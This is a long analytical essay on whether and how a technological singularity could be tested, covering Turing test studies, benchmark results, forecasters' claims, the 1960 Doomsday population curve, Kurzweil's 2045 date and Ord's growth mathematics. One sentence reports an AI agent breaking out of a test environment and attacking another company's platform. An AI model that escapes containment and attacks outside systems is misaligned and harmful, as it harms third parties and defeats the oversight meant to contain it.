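Most people who argue about the singularity rely on smaller milestones, the oldest of which is the Turing test. GPT-4.5 passed it in a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, but UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that this success depended on a prompt that gave the model a character to play. Without that prompt, judges picked the model as the human only 36 percent of the time.

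Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, said it was premature to claim that a computer had passed the test. They removed the time limit and used Turing's own benchmark, which is how often interrogators go wrong when a man pretends to be a woman. Their interrogators correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 of 37 games, no better than chance, and the computer in 36 of 37.

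| Model and instructions | Time limit | Judges took the model for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a character to play | 5 minutes | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, without one | 5 minutes | 36% |
| GPT-5, with a character to play (a later replication) | 15 minutes | 59% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to pose as a student | none | 3% |

Temtsin and colleagues suggested that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but their own data give this little support. Game length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, and GPT-5 still did better than chance at fifteen minutes. The older model and the different prompt seem more likely explanations. Honest observers can still disagree about whether a machine has passed the test, 76 years after Turing described it.

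Newer tests have lasted months instead of decades. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

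On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI, and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, so nobody has to rely on a judge's impression to know that this milestone has been reached.

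Yet few people concluded from these results that the singularity had happened. One explanation is that the milestones were badly chosen. Bergen said that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", because the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, not by reasoning well. For the mathematical milestones, people pick problems whose answers can be checked, since otherwise nobody could tell when AI had solved them, and those may be the problems that suit AI best. John Sous, one of the Yale researchers who re-marked the physics tests, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however difficult, but says it is not yet clear whether AI can run research from start to finish.

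Claims of AI breakthroughs are harder to check in physics than in mathematics. A physicist argued in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that a valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, whereas a physical theory has to survive observation. Five days after the Riemann proof, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a new approach to quantum gravity, developed with a great deal of help from GPT-6 Astra. No program could determine whether the approach deserved praise, and the reactions collected in IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) ranged from praise by OpenAI's chief executive to the critic Peter Woit calling it a "publicity stunt".

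The other explanation is that sceptics moved the standard once AI had met it. This is true of those who had treated a test as the mark of real intelligence and found fault with it only after a machine passed. Other sceptics had objected beforehand. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything, so a follower of Searle who dismissed the 2025 result was applying the same standard as before. In early 2026, months before the Riemann proof, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, said that solving a conjecture would not be enough for AGI and that groundbreaking new conjectures were needed, as heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported.

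After a machine succeeds at a task, people may conclude that the task needed less intelligence than they had assumed, and that can be an honest correction. But someone who misjudged one milestone this way should be less sure about the next, and expect AI to pass it sooner than intuition suggests.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Believers can move the standard too, by lowering it until the present meets it. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He called the use of AI in AI research a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement. He also expected wonders to become routine and people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the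 singularity is already here*).

In January 2026, Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity", which, according to LaPresse (2026), he described as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. Later that month, he said that AI smarter than any human might come by the end of the year, or the next year at the latest (The Star, *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here*, 2026). He had therefore declared the singularity before AI met his own description of it. In February, he called a website for AI agents the beginning of the singularity (Ma, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*, 2026). Electrek (2026) pointed out that he had also predicted AGI by 2025, and had moved the date to 2026 when it didn't come.

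A claim that the singularity has begun has no deadline and is easy to confirm. Quiroz-Gutierrez observed that if the transformation starts while people are in control and daily life seems normal, each new capability can count as a further sign of it. Sceptics cannot cite ordinary life as evidence against Altman's version, because it predicts that too.

Altman made some forecasts that anyone can check. He thought systems that can figure out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. Mathematical results from 2026 bear out the first forecast. But someone who expected rapid, ordinary progress could have made the same forecast, so its success is only weak evidence that a singularity is under way. Altman also sketches the 2030s in some detail, which he could not do if he were past a prediction horizon in the strong sense.

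The critics offered rough tests for whether a singularity had happened. Marcus argued that AI met none of the usual definitions: people can still switch the systems off, there is no age of abundance, humans haven't merged with computers, and no machine far surpasses everyone. In a separate incident, an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's platform. Commenting on it, Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that losing control of an AI would be part of a singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, which had not happened.

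In 2026 Hassabis told an audience that "we're at the foothills of the singularity", and he told Semafor that he used the word for the era we are in. He expected people to recognise this only ten years later, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

Dating the start of something in hindsight can be scientific. The committee that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. But the committee works from published measures of income, employment and production, and it would not have declared a recession if those had kept rising. To make the claim that the singularity has already begun testable, its supporters would have to say what they expect by 2036 and which outcome would show that it had not begun by 2026.

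### Criteria written in advance

Forecasting questions and bets try to specify what would count. The forecasting site Metaculus has long asked when someone will announce the first general AI. To count, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, and reach set scores on a test of knowledge and a test of programming. Observers could mostly agree on whether a system had done these things, but they might not care. A superintelligence that was bad at controlling robot hands would fail, and a system that met all four conditions might leave human affairs much as they were.

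Marcus's ten tasks come from a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would manage eight of them by the end of 2027. A tester can examine some of the results, such as more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but judging others, such as a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, is a matter of taste. Marcus's count of two is one bettor's opinion, and a bet like this needs judges both sides accept.

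Fixing the rule beforehand makes it harder to explain a result away. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test held in Finnish. The researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, but they had registered a criterion for passing before the games began. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, which is about what chance would produce, so the researchers reported a pass against their own expectation. The study was small for a rule of this kind, and its results are also compatible with judges who would be right considerably more often than wrong in the long run.

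### The 1911 test

Hassabis proposed a harder criterion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training an AI on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (HotNews.ro, *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, 2026). If it could, he said, "that would be AGI" (quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*). The result would be clear, since physicists could compare the machine's equations with Einstein's. The test also addresses the complaint about well-defined problems, because the machine would have to work out on its own what needed explaining.

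This test is hard to run because later knowledge can leak into the training text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from 1700 to 1913. They had to strip out library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions, and wrote that removing every trace of later knowledge remains difficult. An earlier model by another team, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named the American president of 1936. If a machine did produce general relativity, sceptics would reasonably suspect that its training text contained later knowledge.

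Failure would be just as open to dispute. The text that Luo and colleagues used was 0.13 percent Royal Society papers and included nothing in German, the language in which Einstein published. Their model scored 43 percent on a set of easy science questions, while a smaller modern model scored 77 percent. Berecki, in *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, reported that a project called Machina Mirabilis had restricted AI to early-twentieth-century knowledge and that the AI had failed to produce relativity or quantum physics. That could mean that AI lacks Einstein's creativity, or only that a model trained on old books is not very capable.

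The choice of cutoff year also matters. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has argued that Einstein's great step was finding the right starting assumptions, above all that a person in a closed elevator cannot tell gravity from acceleration. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy grants that a language model could probably derive general relativity if given those assumptions. Einstein published the link between gravity and acceleration in 1907 and developed it in a 1911 paper, so the training data of a machine with a 1911 cutoff might already contain the crucial idea. A 1906 cutoff would make the test much harder and leave even less text to learn from.

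NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported Musk's argument that Einstein was so exceptional that a machine able to match him would be a superintelligence, not merely an AGI. He and Hassabis could therefore agree that a machine had passed the test and still disagree about whether to call it an AGI or a superintelligence. Neither label would settle whether a singularity was coming, because a machine that can rediscover the physics of 1915 might not be able to design a better machine.

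## Dates calculated from past growth

Fitting a curve to past growth gives a predicted value for every year before the final date, which anyone can compare with what happened. The historian Henry Adams tried something like this in the 1900s. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that he started from the rate at which coal production doubled, extended the pattern to human thought, and expected progress to look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Nobody can say how far thought fell short, because Adams had no unit for it. A later forecast is more useful because it concerned population, which governments count.

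### The population forecast of 1960

In *Doomsday*, published in the journal *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The paper was not about AI, but later writers applied the same kind of equation to machine intelligence.

Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food and space, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that this may not hold for creatures that can communicate. People form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at dealing with hunger, disease and other hazards. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

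growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

The data determine the constants a₀ and k. In Ord's notation, r equals 1 + 1/k. This is above 1 for any positive k, so the equation has a finite-time singularity at some date t₀:

N = K / (t₀ − t)ᵏ

To find the constants, the authors collected 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, checked for estimates that merely repeated one another, and fitted the curve by least squares. The result was

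N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent, and the date was uncertain by 5.5 years either way. Because k is close to 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population, and each doubling takes about half the time left until the predicted date. The paper gives this fraction as 0.445, but its formula yields 0.50. The 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, but the fit is too loose to identify a day. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the 13th was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

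To support the date, von Foerster and colleagues argued that, with the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years, since they had to extrapolate "only 4 percent" beyond their last data point. That percentage is measured in calendar years since the time of Christ, but the extrapolation covers infinitely many doublings of the population.

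It is hard to tell how seriously von Foerster and his co-authors meant the prediction. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe people would breed to infinity and was using the equation to get attention. The paper ends with a proposal for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism for holding the population steady, which would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half. When critics wrote to Science, von Foerster defended the mathematics and never said he was joking. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found that he had once sent the journal a withering reply to a letter and learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke.

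### The curve and the count

The equation can be tested whatever its authors intended. The table compares it with United Nations estimates, all rounded.

| Start of year | Population on the curve | Real population | Yearly growth on the curve | Real yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
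| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |
| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | over 100% | 0.8% |

The forecast is wrong even allowing for its margin of error. With the date at its latest value, in 2032, the curve still gives about 29 billion people for the start of 2026. Setting the other two constants at the most favourable ends of their ranges as well lowers this only to 26 billion, three times the real number.

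For a long time, the numerical predictions that *Doomsday* made for the decades ahead looked good, even though the theory sounded absurd. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. The real population was above the predicted curve by more than 10 percent in 1975 and about 7 percent in 1987. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

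The curve overtook the real population only around 1993 or 1994. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives 1993, but according to an abstract from the Canadian Mathematical Society (2010), the population was still above the curve in 1994. By 2000 the curve was about 12 percent too high, well outside the typical error of the original fit.

The equation's failure was visible much sooner in growth rates than in population totals. In 1987, when Umpleby found the population ahead of schedule, it was growing by about 1.8 percent a year, but the equation required 2.5 percent and rising. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the evident divergence to the late 1970s, which makes sense for the growth rate but not for the totals. A test of a claim of accelerating growth should therefore check the acceleration first,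 because the total can stay on schedule for years after the acceleration has stopped.

### Why it failed

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now a little under half what it was in 1960. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the demographer Dean Spears explains that the earlier boom came from sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease, which kept more children alive, rather than from larger families. But death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Contraception, schooling for women and the move to cities also lowered the birth rate.

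A simpler objection was available in 1960. Even if nobody died, a population could not grow faster than its birth rate, and the highest national birth rates are around 50 per thousand people a year, which limits growth to about 5 percent a year. The curve passes 5 percent in about 2007, so the equation had to fail by then, however inventive large populations might be. Spears says that specialists at the time knew there was no reason to expect such growth to continue, and some of them told Science that the forecast was "manifestly absurd". The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen is more forgiving, and told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, almost as soon as the paper was published, though Cohen says nobody knew it then.

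"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gave a reason for the acceleration that later growth contradicted, so the forecast's conditional wording does not fully excuse its failure. The paper said only that population would approach infinity if it went on growing as before, but it also argued that larger numbers make the growth rate rise. It predicted "with considerable confidence" that the technology to support everyone would keep pace for at least three more generations. Food production did keep pace, but since 1960 the population has grown from 3 billion to more than 8 billion while its growth rate has more than halved, which is the opposite of what the paper's premise implies. SciTechDaily is therefore too generous in suggesting that the forecast failed because the world began to do what the paper recommended. In Popper's terms, the paper had found a trend that depended on certain conditions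 and ended when they changed.

### Later dates from the same curve

Other hyperbolic fits give different dates. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and economic output. *Hominid evolution* (2010) gives about 2040. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) gives 2037, though it reports that growth has departed from the curve since about 1950. A blog post, *End of the world in 2026*, lets readers adjust the fit with sliders and notes that 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17.

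The data hardly constrain the date if the exponent can change a little. Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and could accommodate them with exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, respectively. Von Foerster and colleagues had also let the exponent vary, but they calculated their uncertainty of 5.5 years by assuming that one hyperbola described all two thousand years.

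Yakovenko found that, with modern estimates, the hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, a period he connects with the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Growth between 10,000 BCE and 1700 follows a much slower curve, which reaches its singularity in the year 3130. If those estimates are right, an extrapolation made in Elizabeth I's time would have missed 2026 by about 1,100 years, not 110. Birchenall shows that extrapolation can also give a date that is too early. An observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated from the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

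By Lakatos's standard, a revision that only moves the date is degenerating. Yakovenko risked being proved wrong by predicting that the singularity would become a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a decline. That forecast already looks doubtful. Popular Science puts the present population at around 8.3 billion, above the predicted peak, although Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations. The United Nations expects growth to continue to around 10 billion.

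### From people to ideas

Another way to save the theory is to identify which part of it failed. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) replaced the vague idea of coalitions with an economic mechanism. More people produce more inventions, and everyone benefits from each one because technology is "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use an invention without using it up.

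In its simplest form, the model takes three steps. Let p be the population and A the level of technology. Because land is limited, output per person is Ap^(α−1), with α between 0 and 1, so each person gets less as numbers rise. The second step is Malthus's assumption that people have more children whenever output per person is above subsistence, until numbers have pushed it back down. Population then depends on technology alone and is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Finally, each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at a rate gp, where g is a constant. Together these give

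growth rate of population = gp / (1 − α)

This is von Foerster's result with k equal to 1, but Kremer could test it with a prediction that nobody could have derived from the 1960 equation. If larger populations invent more, then among societies with no contact, those that start out larger should advance faster. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age had cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. When Europeans arrived thousands of years later, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. There are only four cases, and other differences, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate, might explain the order.

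People still produce ideas, and ideas still raise output, but the feedback loop in Kremer's model broke when richer people stopped having more children as output rose. Kremer claimed only that the growth rate would be proportional to population "over most of history".

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, instead of population. Output can keep accelerating when population does not, if each person produces more. Roodman also added random shocks to the growth rate, which otherwise depends on the size of the economy, so the model gives probabilities for a range of futures. Fitted to data from many millennia, it implies that an explosion to infinity is essentially inevitable, with a median date of 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*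 restates this as an event that is easier to observe, a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

Roodman called the infinite result implausible, and added that if the model included natural resources that people can use up, an explosion could lead to an implosion. He concluded that the world economy tends in the long run towards instability, not towards the steady growth that rich countries have had for a century or so. The steady growth of recent decades is one of the things his model reproduces poorly.

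The evidence from world output is also not fully independent of the population curve. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that the economist Bradford DeLong built one of the two main long-run series of world output partly on Kremer's population estimates. Where people lived near subsistence, output was roughly proportional to population, so if one follows a hyperbola, the other will too.

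### Could AI restore the loop?

Scott Alexander's 2019 essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* connected this history to AI. It argued that growth sped up for most of history because more people had more ideas, more ideas raised output, and more output fed more people. The last link broke around 1960, when countries could still use money to send more of their people to university but could no longer turn it into ever more people. AI might restore the link, because money can buy computers. If those computers can do research, a richer world can run more of them and become richer still. Alexander thought this could work even with machines not much smarter than people, but that growth would probably meet some other bottleneck eventually.

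A sceptic will suspect that the theory is an ad hoc repair. The curve implied that growth would run away, it didn't, and now the theory relies on a technology that had not yet arrived to restart the acceleration. Part of the theory does only accommodate what people already knew. By 2019 everyone could see that growth had stopped accelerating, so explaining this is only weak evidence for the theory.

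But Solomonoff's 1985 model already contained the loop Alexander uses, in which money buys machine researchers who make the next ones cheaper. Population was still running ahead of von Foerster's forecast then, so the loop was not invented to save the curve. Adding the loop also leads to predictions that von Foerster's version did not make. Growth in output should stay steady or slow down while the number of researchers depends on human births. It should speed up once machines can replace researchers and people can use the proceeds to build more machines, even if the human population is shrinking. A biological limit on birth rates would no longer matter, because copies of a program don't need years to grow up.

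*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) works out a similar argument in detail. Over the past ten thousand years, labour, capital and technology could all accumulate, and each could help increase the others. After fertility fell, more output no longer led to more labour, and for about 150 years income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate. Davidson asked whether advanced AI might lead to growth of more than 30 percent a year by 2100, which at least gives the theory a specific growth rate and deadline.

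The prediction could fail in two ways even if AI becomes an excellent researcher. First, new ideas may get harder to find so quickly that extra researchers only maintain the current growth rate. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* treats diminishing returns as the most plausible assumption. In such models, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, and growth accelerates only if rising output increases the number of researchers enough to overcome the diminishing returns. Second, research may depend on inputs that money cannot quickly increase, such as results from clinical trials that take years.

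By Lakatos's standard, the repair is better than ad hoc but not yet progressive, because its new prediction has not come true. If machines did nearly all research for a decade, their numbers grew with spending, and world output still rose by about 3 percent a year, that would count heavily against Alexander. In either case, AI can't vindicate the 1960 date, because that date was calculated from counts of people.

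### How Kurzweil got 2045

Kurzweil instead derives his date from his law of accelerating returns, which starts from the observation that a single technology usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off. As Fisher and Severini describe his argument, a new technology takes over on a steeper curve before the old one is exhausted, so the succession as a whole keeps growing exponentially without end. His main example is computing, in which electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits, while the price of a calculation kept falling.

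In his equations, the computing power that a unit of money buys, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. Knowledge in turn grows in proportion to V multiplied by N, the amount people spend on computation:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂NV

These give ordinary exponential growth if spending is constant, and the double exponential that Sandberg described if spending grows exponentially. Neither curve contains a date for a singularity. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann wrote in *Singular Simplicity* (2008) that one arrives at the singularity by working exponential growth through "to its logical conclusion". But exponential growth has no end point, so Kurzweil needed a further step to choose a year.

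He took that step in *The Singularity Is Near* by comparing machines with brains. He estimated that reproducing what a human brain does takes about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains, a rounded-up human population, would then come to 10²⁶. By his projection, a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computation, it would be buying a billion times as much:

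10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second

Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045 because he thought machine intelligence would by then have a billion times the estimated capacity of all human brains together, enough to transform human life profoundly.

The arithmetic is fine, but it shows no break at a billion times human capacity. If Kurzweil had chosen a million instead, the same curve would have given a date several years earlier, and a higher threshold would have given a later one. Even if thousand-dollar computers did perform 10²⁶ calculations per second in 2045, no singularity would follow without the right software. A singularity could also arrive years earlier, on much less hardware, if someone found more efficient methods.

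Even on the price of computation, Kurzweil can reconcile the law with a stall in chip progress by saying that one S-curve is ending and the next has yet to begin. For a stall to count against the law, he would have to say how long a gap between two technologies may last.

### The chart of milestones

Kurzweil also claimed that the acceleration is far older than computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, including the first mammals, the first humans, farming and printing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis means ten times as many years. The points fall close to a straight line, with billions of years between the earliest events and decades between the latest.

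Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting and whose collection of milestones Kurzweil had used, objected that the choice of milestones produces the curve. Someone has to judge whether the personal computer belongs on the same chart as the first cells with a nucleus, and people know recent history in much more detail than the distant past. If they list the telephone, the radio and the computer as separate events but a hundred million years of evolution as one, the gaps between events will shrink towards the present whatever the real pace of change was.

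Kurzweil replied that he had not relied on his own selection. He charted events from fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Most of the compilers had no interest in proving a singularity, and their events fell along the same line. This answers the charge that Kurzweil picked the points to suit himself. But the compilers all lived in roughly the same period and could all have given more space to recent events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

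Kevin Kelly pointed out another problem, with how the chart is drawn, in his 2006 essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Suppose an author lists events that happened 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, and keeps halving. The gap after each event is half its age, and on Kurzweil's axes the points form a straight line. The gaps also shrink to nothing at the moment the author draws the chart. Someone who did the same in 1900 would have found the gaps shrinking to nothing in 1900. The milestone chart therefore can't support 2045 in particular, because the choice of axis sets the date on which it converges.

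A better test would use lists written long ago. If a historian in 1900 crowded events towards 1900 as modern authors crowd them towards the present, the acceleration is probably an effect of perspective. Kurzweil would have a stronger case if the old lists spread their events more evenly and modern lists showed a faster pace since 1900 than any old list shows for its own time.

Modis proposed a test that looks forward instead. He argued that the milestones fit an S-curve about as well as an exponential, since the first half of an S-curve looks much the same, and that the two differ mainly in what should come next. If the trend is exponential, milestones should keep arriving faster. In an article published online in 2021, he wrote that the exponential trend implied about five new milestones in the previous twenty years, each as important as the internet, nuclear energy or the discovery of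 the structure of DNA, and that he could find none. The test could have come out in Kurzweil's favour, so it deserves some weight. However, Modis himself decided what counted as a milestone, and he was writing before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Someone who expects a singularity would certainly include large language models if they made the list today.

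## Why measured acceleration does not settle the matter

Researchers now give successive AI models the same tests, so judging whether AI progress is speeding up no longer requires relying on lists of milestones. Several of these measurements show acceleration. It is much harder to tell whether this is the start of a singularity, because the same recent trend could lead to very different futures.

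### The steep part is always just ahead

Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". The blogger amitp (2005) objected that exponential curves have no knee. A graph seems to have one because its scale has to fit the highest value. If a quantity doubles every year, the last year's growth always takes up half the height of the graph. On a graph drawn ten years later, the old steep part is almost flat along the bottom, at less than a thousandth of the new height, and there is a new steep part at the right-hand edge.

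Kevin Kelly drew the general conclusion in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the 2006 essay on his website The Technium that also criticised the milestone chart. He called the singularity "a traveling mirage" because, as long as growth is exponential, it seems close from every point on the curve. It would have seemed just as close to anyone who drew the graph in the past.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, agreed that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but replied that the level it has reached is what matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the network's growth from 10 million nodes to 80 million changed the world, although it looks identical to the earlier growth on a logarithmic graph.

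This is a good reply, but it means that the curve can't be the whole argument. Nothing in the node counts shows that 10 million is a more important number than 10,000. To predict a break, a forecaster needs separate evidence about what happens at a given level. When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, a reader made the related objection that the rules by which a society works can change abruptly while the quantity behind the change rises smoothly. Someone who appears to be Kelly replied, accepting the objection and admitting to having conflated the two ideas. So Kelly's argument shows that a steep graph doesn't imply an imminent break, but it doesn't rule one out.

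The argument also applies only to exponential growth. According to *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, such growth is very common in nature and society and doesn't make a quantity special. A hyperbola, however, has a special moment, the date on which it goes to infinity. Ord shows that even if the doubling time of AI capability were shrinking, a finite-time singularity would not necessarily follow.

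### Faster than exponential and still finite

In the standard equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, all growth faster than exponential ends in a finite-time singularity. Ord suspected that this was a product of the formula, and replaced it with a more general one:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f can be any rule that gives the speed of improvement at each level of capability. To find out whether A ever reaches infinity, Ord adds up the time that the climb takes. At level A the speed is f(A), so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The whole climb from the starting level A₀ takes

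t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If this integral converges, meaning that it has a finite value, there is a finite-time singularity at t*. If it diverges, capability is finite on every date. (Progress must also stay above zero at every level, since an AI that got stuck somewhere would never climb past that point.)

If f(A) = A², capability climbs from 10 to infinity in a tenth of a unit of time. If f(A) = A, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If f(A) = A log A, the speed rises more than in proportion to capability, so the curve eventually overtakes every exponential, but there is still no finite-time singularity. The time needed to reach A is given by the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log log A, and this grows extremely slowly but without limit. The resulting curve is a double exponential, A₀ raised to the power eᵗ.

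Ord thinks such a rule could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of A. He notes that Kurzweil, in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, preferred this rule because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

The table applies the formula to four rules, with k set to 1 and capability starting at 10.

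| f(A) | Time to reach 10¹⁰⁰ | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 228 | never |
| A^1.001 | 203 | 998 |
| A log A | 4.6 | never |
| A² | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If an AI's capability A grew at a rate of A^1.001, its growth would be hard to tell from an exponential for a very long time, yet it would reach infinity in finite time. If the rate were A log A, capability would reach 10¹⁰⁰ more than forty times sooner but would never become infinite. At a given level of capability, the second AI would grow faster until roughly 10³⁹⁶⁰, a range from which nobody will ever collect data. An observer who judged by recorded growth would therefore wrongly pick the second AI as the one heading for a singularity.

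### Each round of improvement takes time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't help build the next one until it exists. Ord compares this to the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, and in AI it may be months or years.

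If every round of improvement takes six months, ten years contain twenty rounds. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability after ten years is finite however large the gains are. The rule f(A) = A², which gave a singularity in a tenth of a unit of time, gives only double exponential growth when rounds have a fixed length.

A finite-time singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that one occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. He calls the first requirement the Zeno condition.

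Solomonoff's example meets the Zeno condition because its rounds take 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years in total. Rounds can keep getting shorter without meeting the condition. If the nth round takes 1/n years, the total 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. About 12,400 rounds would finish in the first ten years and about 270 million in the first twenty, but the number finished by any date would be finite.

Ord gives two examples that show how misleading measured growth can be. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. Capability grows extremely fast, but there is no finite-time singularity. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to capability. This much slower process does have a finite-time singularity, after about 100.6 years. By year 90, capability would have risen by only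 about 225 points, and it would then grow without limit over the next ten and a half years.

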